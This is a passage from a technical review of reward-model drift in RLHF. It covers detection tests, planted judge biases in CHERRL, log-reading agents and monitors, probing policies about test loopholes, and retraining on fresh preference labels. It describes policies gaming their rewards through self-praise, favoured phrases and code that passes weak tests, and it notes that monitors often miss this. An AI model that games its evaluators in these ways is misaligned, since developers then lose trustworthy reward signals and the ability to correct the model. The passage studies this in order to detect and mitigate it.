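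The new baseline has to be estimated from fresh audit labels that the retraining did not use. With 300 labels, an error rate of 0.25 has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the estimate is 2.5 points too low, the CUSUM above gives a false alarm about every 870 labels instead of every 2,450. If it is 2.5 points too high, the average delay in detecting a jump to 0.35 grows from 125 labels to about 190.

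Frequent resets can also hide a slow decline. Suppose each retrained reward model starts with an error rate on the current answers 4 points higher than the one before. After five rounds the error rate has risen from 25% to 45%, yet no single step exceeded the 5-point allowance, because each reset made the higher rate the new baseline. A second test with a fixed limit would catch the decline, for example by raising an alarm whenever the error rate exceeds 30%, whatever the latest baseline. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention that their method works with an absolute limit like this.

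Restarting the test after each retraining also weakens the false alarm guarantee. A betting test with an alarm level of 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, but ten such tests have up to a 10% chance of raising at least one. A developer who expects ten rounds and wants to keep the total chance at 1% has to raise the alarm level to 1,000, which adds about 90 labels to each detection delay in the example above. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software for such tests. The software keeps the response to an alarm separate from the detector, because evidence of a change does not show whether retraining is the right remedy.

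## Tests of detection on training runs with a known onset of reward hacking

Detectors are hard to test on an ordinary training run because there is no ground truth to check an alarm against. Nobody knows the true quality of the policy's answers. A reward model or judge usually has several biases at once, and it is hard to tell which the policy is exploiting. It is also unclear when the exploitation began, so an alarm at step 400 might be 10 steps late or 300.

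Researchers can avoid this problem by building in the flaw themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training environment that builds the flaw into language-model judges.

### Planting a bias in a judge

CHERRL uses two judges. One scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, and this clean score plays the part of the gold reward. The other checks only whether the answer contains one chosen feature. The policy trains on

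proxy score = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. Adding the feature is therefore worth as much as raising the clean score from 0.4 to 0.9.

The CHERRL team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on an instruction-following dataset (VerInstruct) and on health questions (HealthBench). For each dataset, they planted four biases in separate runs, favouring particular words (lexical bias), kind closing phrases (tone), a rigid text structure (format) and statements praising the answer itself (self-praise).

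The team dated the onset of reward hacking using two measures. The first is the reward gap, the average proxy score minus the average clean score. This gap equals half the share of answers that earn the bonus. The second is the share of answers with a proxy score of at least 0.99 that use the shortcut, as detected by simple pattern-matching rules. Onset is the first step at which both measures, averaged over five steps, reach their thresholds. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, the team tried 12 combinations, with thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and 15% to 30% for the shortcut share. The most frequent result is the reference onset, and the range of results is the reference interval.

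This rule dates when the policy starts exploiting the bias, and quality does not necessarily fall at that point. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It ended at 36.1 with the self-praise bias, but at 44.4 with the lexical bias, which is still above its starting score.

The clean judge also only approximates human judgment. Two members of the team scored a sample of answers, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. Such errors do not affect the reward gap, because the clean score cancels out of it, but they make small changes in quality hard to confirm.

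### Which biases the policy finds first

Six of the eight settings produced reward hacking. The policy did not exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, and the team suspects that both features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover. The table lists the other six settings, along with estimates from two detectors described below.

| Setting | Odds ratio | Reference onset (interval) | Log-reading agent | Fixed monitor |
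|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 | no alarm |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 | no alarm |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 | no alarm |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The team explains the order of the onsets by how each shortcut relates to answer quality early in training. They took the answers from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. The odds ratio is the odds that a successful answer contains the shortcut, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. For example, if 10% of unsuccessful answers contain self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 means about 5.6% of successful ones do. Rewarding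 good answers then discourages self-praise, and the policy takes longer to learn that self-praise raises the reward.

This agrees with the earlier formula for how fast the average error grows, Var(e) + Cov(e, r*). A shortcut that is more common in bad answers has a negative covariance with quality, which slows the growth.

The two self-praise runs fit this explanation well, but the rest of the evidence is thin. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, and a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The team also repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that the pattern held, but their figures mostly show the opposite when those two settings are compared. The format bias on VerInstruct always took hold later than the lexical bias on HealthBench (steps 262 to 316, against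 70 to 133), yet it had the higher odds ratio in five of six comparisons, which cover three bonus sizes and odds ratios from the first 30 or 60 steps. The format bias may have taken hold later partly because the format was harder to produce. When the team asked Qwen3-4B outright for each feature, it produced the required format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%.

Each setting in the table is also a single run, and onset can vary between runs of the same recipe. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and defined onset as the first step at which half of the answers exploit a loophole. Using the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more runs with the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%. Single runs presumably vary more than these medians, so the differences between steps 68, 91 and 116 in the table could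 be due to chance, though the much later onsets of the self-praise runs probably are not. *SimHack* also found that a policy that exploits a loophole more often before training does not necessarily reach onset sooner.

### Finding the onset in a finished log

CHERRL's detection agent is a language model that investigates a training log. It receives the rubrics and each sample's training step, prompt, answer and proxy score, but not the clean scores or the identity of the planted bias. It can read samples, run statistics or its own Python code, and keep track of hypotheses. In the successful investigations that the team examined, the agent first sampled the whole run coarsely and guessed at a shortcut by comparing early and late answers. It then measured how common the shortcut was at the steps in between and searched more closely where it began to spread.

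The better version of the agent, which runs on Qwen3.5-plus, placed the onset inside the reference interval in four runs and missed by 5 and 6 steps in the other two. That is a total of 11 steps, against 20 for a version that runs on an open-weight model. The team also gave the logs to Claude Code, a general coding agent, which missed by a total of 80 to 329 steps depending on the underlying model. The 80-step result also used Qwen3.5-plus, so in that comparison the specialized agent's advantage comes from its tools and instructions.

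A few large misses produce much of the difference. With Claude Haiku, one run contributed 302 of the 329 steps, and with Claude Opus, one contributed 180 of 224. The measure can also count an inaccurate estimate as exact when the interval is wide, as on the VerInstruct format run, where the better agent's estimate came 82 steps after the reference onset.

The fixed monitors performed worst. They are language models that read the policy's written reasoning and final answer at 16 evenly spaced steps, with three examples per step, and judge each step separately. They missed the reward hacking in three of the six runs, and showing them the proxy score did not help. The small samples may be part of the reason. If a shortcut appears in 20% of answers, three random examples will all lack it about half the time.

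CHERRL describes the agent's task as offline and retrospective; the agent reads the whole log, including hundreds of steps after the onset. The result is good evidence that an agent can date reward hacking after the fact, but it does not show that the agent would have raised an alarm in time. The successful searches relied on late answers, in which the shortcut was already obvious. In the HealthBench lexical run, the shortcut spread from 20% to 60% of answers within 18 steps, so a live monitor would have had to react quickly, whereas the CUSUM on audit labels in the earlier example needed 250 steps.

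A live test would give the agent only the log up to the current step and repeat the investigation as training continues. This would be affordable, since one full investigation cost about 5 cents and 30 would cost roughly $1.50. False alarms are a bigger concern, because all six runs in the comparison contained reward hacking and an agent that always reported hacking would not have been penalized. The team had runs without hacking, including the two in which the policy never found the bias, but did not test the detectors on them.

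The agent was also less reliable about the cause than about the date. In the HealthBench lexical run, it diagnosed the problem as growing length, although its evidence included the planted phrase "feel free". Someone who trusted that diagnosis might have added a length penalty and left the real flaw in place.

### Testing the evaluator with altered answers

Evaluator Stress Tests check the evaluator's scores directly for the flaw. They compare how much a score changes when only the answer's format changes with how much it changes when only the content changes.

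The reward model scored the padded ibuprofen answer, C, at 2.5. If removing the headings and padding lowered the score by 1.5, and replacing the advice with wrong advice lowered it by only 0.3 (both drops are invented), the score would be five times as sensitive to format as to content, a bad sign for a medical answer. To follow reward model drift, a developer would have to repeat the test on the policy's current answers. The rewrites must also change only what they are meant to change, and someone has to decide which features count as mere format.

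The evidence for the method is weaker than its headline figures suggest. Its reported precision, the share of flagged episodes that contained reward hacking, is 78.4%, and its recall, the share of hacking episodes that it flagged, is 81.7%. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, reported both figures for the six separate detectors mentioned in the previous section, before the paper contained any stress tests. The figures come from 2,156 expert-labelled episodes of games, simulated robots and similar tasks, so they provide little evidence of how well the method works on language-model answers.

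Two of those six detectors also compare the proxy reward with the true objective throughout training, which a developer using RLHF cannot do without a steady supply of audit labels.

Precision also depends on how common hacking is. If a fifth of the labelled episodes contained hacking, these figures imply that the detectors wrongly flagged about 5.6% of the episodes without hacking. In a run where only 1% of episodes contain hacking, the same detectors would have a precision of about 13%.

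### Asking the policy about the loophole

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes, and a complete suite supplied the gold reward. They counted a program as a hack if its proxy reward was at least 0.8 and its gold reward was below 0.1.

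At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy the same set of hacks and asked whether each program solves the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The warning score is the share of hacks for which all three replies scored at least 4.

The policy became able to answer the three questions in that order, passing the researchers' threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two checks in a row, began at about step 164. The warning score had passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier. Beigi and colleagues picked the 0.35 threshold to describe the run, so a developer would not have known it in advance. However, they report the same order of events with nearby thresholds.

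The warning score also gave information about later hacking that the current hack rate did not. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, the rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high. Reading the policy's written reasoning worked less well than the score, because about a third of the exploit mechanisms that the policy could explain when asked did not appear in that reasoning.

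The warning came late for detecting reward model drift, though. Gold reward peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and was already falling when the score passed 0.35 at step 124. Between those steps, the policy increasingly wrote programs that passed the weak tests but only some of the complete tests. Such programs do not count as hacks. Overoptimization had therefore begun before the warning, and about 60 steps before the predicted hacking.

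The warning score can also stay high after the policy has mostly stopped hacking. At about step 180, the researchers switched the reward to the complete tests. The hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the warning score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests 80 steps after the switch, the hack rate rose to 25% within 22 steps. The score seems to measure what the policy could exploit if the reward allowed it, so an alarm based on it would stay on after a developer had fixed the reward.

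Beigi and colleagues found similar signals in the policy's internal activations a few steps earlier. They derived them from a checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had set in, so a live monitor would need signals derived from a previous run.

### What each method requires

The log-reading agent requires the least from developers, since any developer can save prompts, answers and scores. Beigi and colleagues' questions require a collection of known hacks, and building that collection requires gold scores. A developer could collect hacks from earlier runs, but the questions would then cover only loopholes like the ones already found.

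Deng and colleagues predict the onset before a run begins. For each prompt, their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other answer, and learns from past runs how each batch of training changes them. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the median onset for recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model to within 11.3%. This was more accurate than estimating the onset from five runs of the recipe itself. However, the simulator needs past runs from the same environment, with their hacks labelled.

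| Method | What the developer must supply | What it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent | Prompts, answers, scores and rubrics from the whole run | An approximate onset and a likely shortcut, after the fact |
| Fixed monitor | Samples of the policy's reasoning and answers | A list of suspicious checkpoints |
| Evaluator Stress Tests | Careful rewrites of current answers, and access to the evaluator | The influence of format on the score, at any step |
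| Questions to the policy | Known hacks, saved checkpoints and language-model graders | A forecast of hacking during the run |
| SimHack | Earlier runs in the same environment with labelled hacks | A forecast of the onset before the run |

### From planted biases to learned reward models

None of the results above come from a reward model trained on human preferences. Such a model's errors differ from the bias planted in CHERRL, which is a single bonus of fixed size for one recognizable feature. If a reward model has learned to prefer longer responses, there is no clear point at which a policy that follows this preference starts hacking. Even a planted bias can take hold too gradually to date precisely, as in the format run on VerInstruct, where the reference interval spans 142 steps.

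Natural errors may also be smaller and more numerous. When the team cut the lexical bonus on HealthBench from 0.5 to 0.3, onset was delayed from step 91 to step 133. A policy that exploits ten small errors at once might show no single pattern that stands out in the log, and the team left combinations of biases to future work. Their agent could also compare answers with the rubrics, but a reward model trained on preferences doesn't provide any. All the planted shortcuts were visible in the text. If the policy had learned to give confident but wrong advice about ibuprofen, the agent would have needed medical knowledge to notice.

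The small policies probably make the problem look easier than it is. In Beigi and colleagues' coding experiments, the final hack rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% with 7 billion and 65% with 14 billion. A larger policy might have found the two biases that Qwen3-4B missed, and might exploit flaws that leave fewer traces. The onset steps are therefore a poor guide to when hacking would begin in other models.

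The experimental method applies to other training setups better than the numerical results do. A developer could add a bonus to their own reward model's scores for answers containing a harmless phrase, train a policy briefly, and check which monitors detect the reward hacking. The size of the bonus should depend on the spread of scores among answers to the same prompt.

However, this would not be a fair test of every signal, because a bonus added after scoring changes neither ensemble disagreement on a given answer nor the reward model's internal representation. To test those signals, the developer would have to plant the bias in the preference labels, for instance by making answers with the phrase win more often, and then train the reward models on those labels. The same runs could test statistical alarm rules such as CUSUM, which the CHERRL comparison did not include. Matching runs without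 the planted bias would provide the missing false alarm rates, with audit labels used to confirm that the reward model remains accurate.

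## Retraining on fresh preference labels: what to collect and what to keep

When audit labels confirm that the reward model scores the policy's current answers inaccurately, the most direct remedy is to have people label more of those answers and retrain the reward model. Iterated RLHF repeats this as the policy changes. In each round, the current policy generates two answers to each prompt, and annotators choose the better one. The developer combines the new comparisons with earlier ones, fits a new reward model and trains the policy against it.

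*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the loop formally, with a preference dataset that grows at every step. It also adds a term to the reward model's loss that favours reward models under which some policy could score very well. This encourages the policy to try answers whose quality is still uncertain given the labels collected so far.

In the ibuprofen example, the policy at β = 0.5 gave the padded answer C 78% of the time. In the next round, annotators would see many pairs of A and C and choose A in 62% of them. A reward model trained on these labels would score C half a point below A. A new policy trained from the reference policy at the same β would then give A 85% of the time and C 6%. Its mean score by the annotators' standard would be 0.88 instead of 0.59.

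### How much several rounds should gain

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their single-round law for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL distance. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. One round covers d/k and adds

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

to the gold reward, so k rounds give

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

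The gain over a single round is βd log k. Its only coefficient is β, so retraining reduces the loss from unfamiliar answers but not the loss from noise in the scores.

With the constants used earlier for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.35, a policy that travels d = 10 against one reward model passes the peak in gold reward at d = 6.4 and ends at 1.9. Splitting the same distance equally would give a gold reward of 4.4 over two rounds and 6.8 over four. Each of the four rounds covers a distance of only 2.5, well short of the peak.

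Gao and colleagues assume that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances from each round sum to the total distance. They also need the single-round law to hold over short distances, but they expect it to break down below some minimum distance.

They scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1, so a gold reward of 6.8 would mean the average answer is 6.8 standard deviations above the starting policy's average. If the scores are normally distributed, fewer than one in 100 billion of the starting policy's answers are that good. A KL distance of 100 nats does not rule out such a gain, because the earlier bound, σ√(2K), allows up to 14.1 with a perfect reward model. But the formula's prediction exceeds this bound from 33 rounds on, and it keeps rising with k because the law's slope is infinite at d = 0.

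The assumption that α stays constant is also doubtful, because it implies that the fourth round improves the answers as much as the first did, however good they already are. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. Both constants also depend on the amount of preference data, so keeping them fixed would probably require a large batch of new labels in every round. Distances add up only if every round moves the policy in the same direction, but a corrected reward model may move it partly back.

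The single-round result may be too pessimistic for runs with a KL penalty. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against fixed reward models, and gold reward levelled off instead of falling. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. In such runs, retraining could still raise the plateau, but there would be little lost reward to recover. A gold reward of 6.8 therefore looks implausible, although several short rounds are probably better than one long one, as the formula implies.

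### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Gao and colleagues left tests of the formula to later work. The closest experiment is in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 million, and a gold model with 7 billion in place of human annotators. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, trained a reward model from the same initial checkpoint, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and one with four.

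In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the KL distance passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances with all three ways of choosing the training data:

| Training data for the reward model | Comparisons in round four | Result in round four |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 4,000 | Highest gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats |
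| Equal samples from every round | 1,000 | Lower, but slightly better than the latest round alone |
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Lowest of the three, but far better than round one |

The full dataset was four times as large as the others, so its lead may have come from the number of labels rather than their age. It was also the only one above the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found, though it may not apply exactly to this set-up. At equal size, replacing three quarters of the newest labels with older ones did no harm and may have helped slightly. One likely reason is that the policy in this comparison restarted from the fine-tuned model every round, so it began by writing the kind of answers that the oldest labels cover, and the reward model had to score those answers accurately too.

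Combining reward models from different rounds made less difference. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, and averaging their weights to make a single model, but neither was clearly better than using the latest reward model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, however, training on the average or lowest score worked much better, and by round four it nearly matched training one reward model on all the data.

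The policy's starting point mattered a great deal. Restarting from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They also tried a compromise that interpolates between the weights of two models:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous final policy

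This improved steadily over the rounds but did not catch up with restarting, and it failed to rescue the seeds that had overoptimized most.

According to Wolf and colleagues, the policy failed to recover because its answers had lost variety. Suppose retraining lowers a padded answer's score by 2 points, and the policy gives that answer with probability p. By the earlier covariance formula, the initial push away from it is proportional to 2p(1 − p). This is 0.34 at p = 78% but only 0.02 at p = 99%, because the policy then hardly ever writes an alternative that training could reinforce.

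These results do not test Gao and colleagues' formula directly, because a restarted policy covers the whole distance again in every round, and the continued policies went far past their peak before new labels arrived. But the results are evidence against constant gains, since most methods improved little after the third round. Some overoptimization also remained after the fourth round. Even in the best configuration, the proxy and gold score distributions diverged again at high KL distances in every round.

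Retraining can be combined with penalties for undesirable behaviours. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for such behaviours during training and write penalties for them. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the behaviours found. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy and an evaluator that keep adapting to each other may settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

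### Continuing under a new reward model

A developer who continues from the current policy can estimate how a retrained reward model will change that policy before training on it. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored samples of the current policy's answers with the old and new reward models. For each feature, such as the number of headings, they computed its covariance with the change in score among answers to the same prompt. A positive covariance predicts that the feature will increase.

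To test this, they retrained copies of a reward model, deliberately changing how much each one rewarded headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. They then trained six overoptimized policies for another 200 steps against each copy, in 54 runs including controls. All 20 forecasts that had the same direction for every starting policy were correct at the end, and the method explained 82% of the variation in the size of the changes. These figures exclude two of the eight altered reward models, which raised the reward for summaries and lowered it for headings. In those runs, answers became so long that 48% and 30% of them hit the length limit.

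The gap between proxy and gold reward was harder to forecast. The forecast ranking of the altered reward models had a 0.94 rank correlation with their effects over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the order of those effects had reversed. Three ordinary upgrades of the reward model kept their order. A short trial run can therefore lead to the wrong choice of reward model, especially if the candidates differ mainly in how they treat a few features.

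### Evidence from larger models

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared one round of label collection with repeated rounds, using a 9-billion-parameter policy and reward models of about the same size. A much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulated the annotators' choices. In the periodic version, they collected 25,600 comparisons from the latest policy, then retrained both models from their original checkpoints on all the comparisons so far. This combination, which worked best for Wolf and colleagues, clearly beat a single round with the same number of labels. Asghari and colleagues did not compare it with keeping less of the old data.

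Asghari and colleagues also tested an online version, which updates both models after every 64 comparisons and never restarts either. It also did much better than a single round, even though continuing from the previous policy was the worst option in the smaller experiment. This may be because the online version received new labels before the policy had moved far. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues prevented by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every sampled answer. The same simulator labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers, so the results do not cover mistakes that the simulator shares with the policy.

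*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's 70-billion-parameter models for social chat. For each generation, Meta labelled conversations with recent models, retrained its reward models and then trained a new policy. In week-long randomized tests with real users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. Engagement is not the same as answer quality, and the report does not compare these policies with one trained against a fixed reward model. The twelfth version failed despite the new labels. In 70.7% of comparisons, far more than usual, one reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's, but the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%.

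### Which answers to label

Labels on another model's answers are a poor substitute for labels on the policy's own. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, two groups of reward models were trained on the same pool of comparisons, one starting from Qwen models and the other from Llama models. Policies trained against a Qwen-based reward model invented details about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of test questions. Policies trained against a Llama-based one left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Labels collected on one kind of policy's answers would therefore include few examples of the other's main fault.

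Pairing current answers with reference answers helps audits find shared faults and also makes better use of training labels. If 78% of the policy's answers are C, only 34% of random pairs of current answers compare C with something else. Pairing each current answer with one from the reference policy raises this to 72%.

Asghari and colleagues used the reward model to choose which pairs to label. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and 100 small output networks on top of the reward model predicted which answer would win in each pair. The simulated annotator then labelled the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, this favoured pairing "positive" with "neutral" over pairing two differently worded versions of "positive". With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method performed as well as a single round with 200,000. Part of this gain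 comes from continuous updating, which the single round lacked. A developer should still label some randomly chosen pairs, because errors that the networks share don't show up as disagreement.

Fresh labels should also cover very good answers, because the policy is moving towards higher scores. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) studied this problem using rubrics instead of a learned reward model. Revising the rubrics after comparing several excellent and varied answers delayed overoptimization. When the rubrics were revised using only a single pair of answers, performance still peaked early and then fell rapidly.

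The prompts can also go out of date. When Nie and colleagues trained the same checkpoint on prompts from the latest model's conversations instead of older ones, engagement depth was 10.6% higher. Both runs used the same reward model, so this result is about training the policy, but it may also be worth labelling answers to recent prompts.

More annotators per pair did not improve Meta's reward models much. Nie and colleagues had three people label each pair. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair agreed with 71.0% of unanimous judgements on test pairs, and one trained only on unanimous pairs agreed with 70.9%. Repeated labels were more useful for testing. On test pairs with a single label, training appeared to raise accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%, whereas on unanimous pairs it rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. Unanimous pairs are easier, though, so accuracy on them overstates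 how well a reward model does on average.

### Which old labels to keep

A developer can choose how much older labels count in retraining. A sliding window keeps only the latest labels, such as those from the last two rounds, while a growing window keeps them all. Decaying weights keep every label but count older ones less. A reservoir sample holds a fixed number of labels, N, with every label collected so far equally likely to be included. Once the reservoir is full, the nth label enters with probability N/n and replaces a randomly chosen one. ADWIN, the detector with a shrinking window, could choose the cut-off automatically, but it needs more labels than most audits provide.

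Whether to keep old labels depends mainly on the kind of drift. Under covariate shift, the old labels are still correct and cover answers that the new labels leave out. In the length example, a reward model with weights on length and its square needs the old pairs of 100 and 200 words as well as the new pairs of 400 and 500 words to learn both weights. The new pairs alone would also fit a rule that shorter is always better.

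If the reward model has only a single weight for length, no window of retained labels works well. Training on only the new labels makes that weight negative, which would push the policy towards very short answers, and training on labels for those would push it back towards long ones. Equal numbers of old and new labels give a weight of zero, so the reward model would ignore length. A developer who sees the policy swing between short and long answers needs a more flexible reward model.

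Old labels are misleading under concept drift. Suppose new instructions ask annotators to prefer answers of about 100 words, and they now choose a 200-word answer over a 100-word one 44% of the time instead of 68%. Training on the old labels would then make the reward model rank the two lengths in the wrong order.

A small change in the standard does not justify discarding everything, because old labels still reduce noise. Suppose one kind of pair has n₀ old labels and n₁ new ones, and the share of people who prefer a particular side, p, has changed by δ. Pooling all the labels then estimates the new share better, in terms of average squared error, than the new labels alone if

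δ² < p(1 − p)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

With 3,000 old labels, 1,000 new ones and a share of p = 0.68, pooling them helps only if the share has changed by less than 1.7 percentage points. With 30 old labels and 10 new ones, the limit is 17 points. A preference dataset contains many kinds of pairs with few labels each, so keeping the old labels is usually better unless the standard has changed a lot.

Meta's reward models give a rare view of this over several months. Nie and colleagues trained each one on all the labels up to a certain date in 2024, then tested it on every batch. The table gives their accuracy on conversations that annotators read without taking part:

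| Labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The reward model's accuracy on a batch was 56% to 62% just before that batch's labels were added to the training data and 72% to 74% afterwards. Its accuracy on older batches stayed the same or rose slightly. If the annotators' standard had changed much, learning the new labels should have made the reward model worse on the old ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this consistency to keeping the labelling guidelines almost unchanged. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, the pattern was similar but accuracy was lower, at 50% to 55% on future batches.

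The table does not include a reward model trained only on the latest batch, so it cannot show whether the old labels improved accuracy on new conversations. It also does not isolate the effect of policy training, because the product and its users changed as well.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) compared old, new and mixed data, but without fresh human labels. Updating the reward model on only the older comparisons lowered the policy's scores on two benchmarks by 6.3 and 3.5 points relative to the mixture. Using only the newer comparisons lowered the policy's scores less but made the reward model slightly worse.

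### Learning from preferences that change

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, studied the case where the standard itself changes. They let the true reward in the Bradley–Terry model depend on time and give each comparison a weight that shrinks with its age. A comparison from time step t then contributes

−γ^(T − t − 1) ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

to the loss at the current step T, where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a comparison counts half as much after about 14 steps. At γ = 1, the formula becomes the ordinary loss.

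Their theory relates γ to the total amount by which the standard changes, B. With T time steps and m features that determine the reward, they set

γ = 1 − √(B/(mT))

In their synthetic experiment, the standard shifted gradually from one set of features to another during the middle third of 100 steps. For this change B is about 3.1, and with eight features the formula gives γ ≈ 0.94. In practice, any γ from 0.5 to 0.9 reached about the same final accuracy. Unweighted training did worst. A sliding window of 33 steps, which contained only labels made after the change, eventually did about as well as decaying weights but took longer to train.

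The next experiments used a 7-billion-parameter language model and direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. One reward model labelled comparisons from before a chosen date and another labelled those from after it, for 10,000 in total. When nearly all the labels reversed and the change was recent, decaying weights improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. In another dataset, where preferences changed gradually, the improvement was over 10 points. But when the two reward models disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer, weighting made no clear difference. Revised labelling guidelines would rarely reverse so many preferences, so the benefit in ordinary RLHF may be small.

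Reducing the weight of older comparisons over time also did no harm when the standard stayed the same. This may not hold for RLHF, because Son and colleagues assigned dates to the comparisons at random, so old and new comparisons covered the same kinds of answers and the new ones could replace the old. After several rounds of policy training, the oldest labels may be the only ones on short answers, and reducing their weight would leave the reward model with little evidence about short answers.

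In one set of experiments, the researchers also chose γ based on when the standard changed. For a change at step 80 of 100, their rule gives γ = 0.77, so the last comparison before the change counts only about 0.5% as much as the newest. A developer who does not know whether or when the standard changed has to find out before using this rule.

### Re-labelling old pairs to tell the two apart

Re-labelling old pairs, which can detect concept drift, also shows how many old labels are out of date. The developer draws a random sample of old pairs, hides the original labels and asks current annotators to judge the pairs under the current instructions.

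Some disagreement with the old labels is normal, so the developer needs a baseline, such as how often two annotators agreed when both labelled the same pair in the original round. Suppose they agreed 72% of the time. If the standard has reversed on a share q of the pairs and annotators are as consistent as before, agreement between old and new labels falls to

0.72 − 0.44q

At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a developer needs about 170 re-labelled pairs to detect a fall in agreement to 62%. Agreement falls that far only if 23% of the preferences have reversed. If 10% have reversed, the developer needs about 840 pairs. Sampling more heavily from topics where the instructions changed would make the test more sensitive.

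Agreement with the old labels could also fall because current annotators are less careful. To rule this out, two of them should label some of the same pairs. If they agree with each other as often as the original annotators did but often disagree with the old labels, the standard has probably changed. The disagreements should then also follow a pattern, such as new labels consistently favouring the shorter answer.

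If agreement is still close to the baseline, the developer should keep the old labels and add new ones. If the disagreements are concentrated in one kind of pair, such as questions about the model's identity, the developer only needs to re-label or remove those pairs. Weighting labels less as they age works better when preferences have changed across many topics and the developer cannot tell which labels are out of date.

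## When to retrain, slow down or roll back

Each round of retraining costs money for labels and computation, but waiting lets the policy keep learning from a reward model that is getting worse. A developer can decide when to retrain by the calendar, by how far the policy has moved, by a detector's alarm, or by weighing the harm of waiting against the cost of retraining.

### Calendar, KL budget or alarm

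Retraining at a fixed interval, such as every week or every 500 training steps, is the easiest to organize because annotators know when there will be work. However, the interval doesn't adjust to how fast the policy is changing. In the earlier example of the scaling law for reinforcement learning, the policy reached a KL distance of 10 nats after 500 steps and 41 nats after 1,000, when gold reward peaked. A policy that moved twice as fast would reach the peak within one 500-step interval.

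A KL budget avoids this problem by triggering retraining once the policy has moved a set distance. The developer should measure that distance from the policy whose answers the annotators last labelled, because the original reference policy becomes less relevant with every round. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n sampling, so the developer has to base the budget on earlier runs with the same algorithm. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods look much more alike when one measures optimization by the rise in proxy reward, so a developer could also retrain after a set rise in that reward. Neither budget shows whether the reward model has become less accurate.

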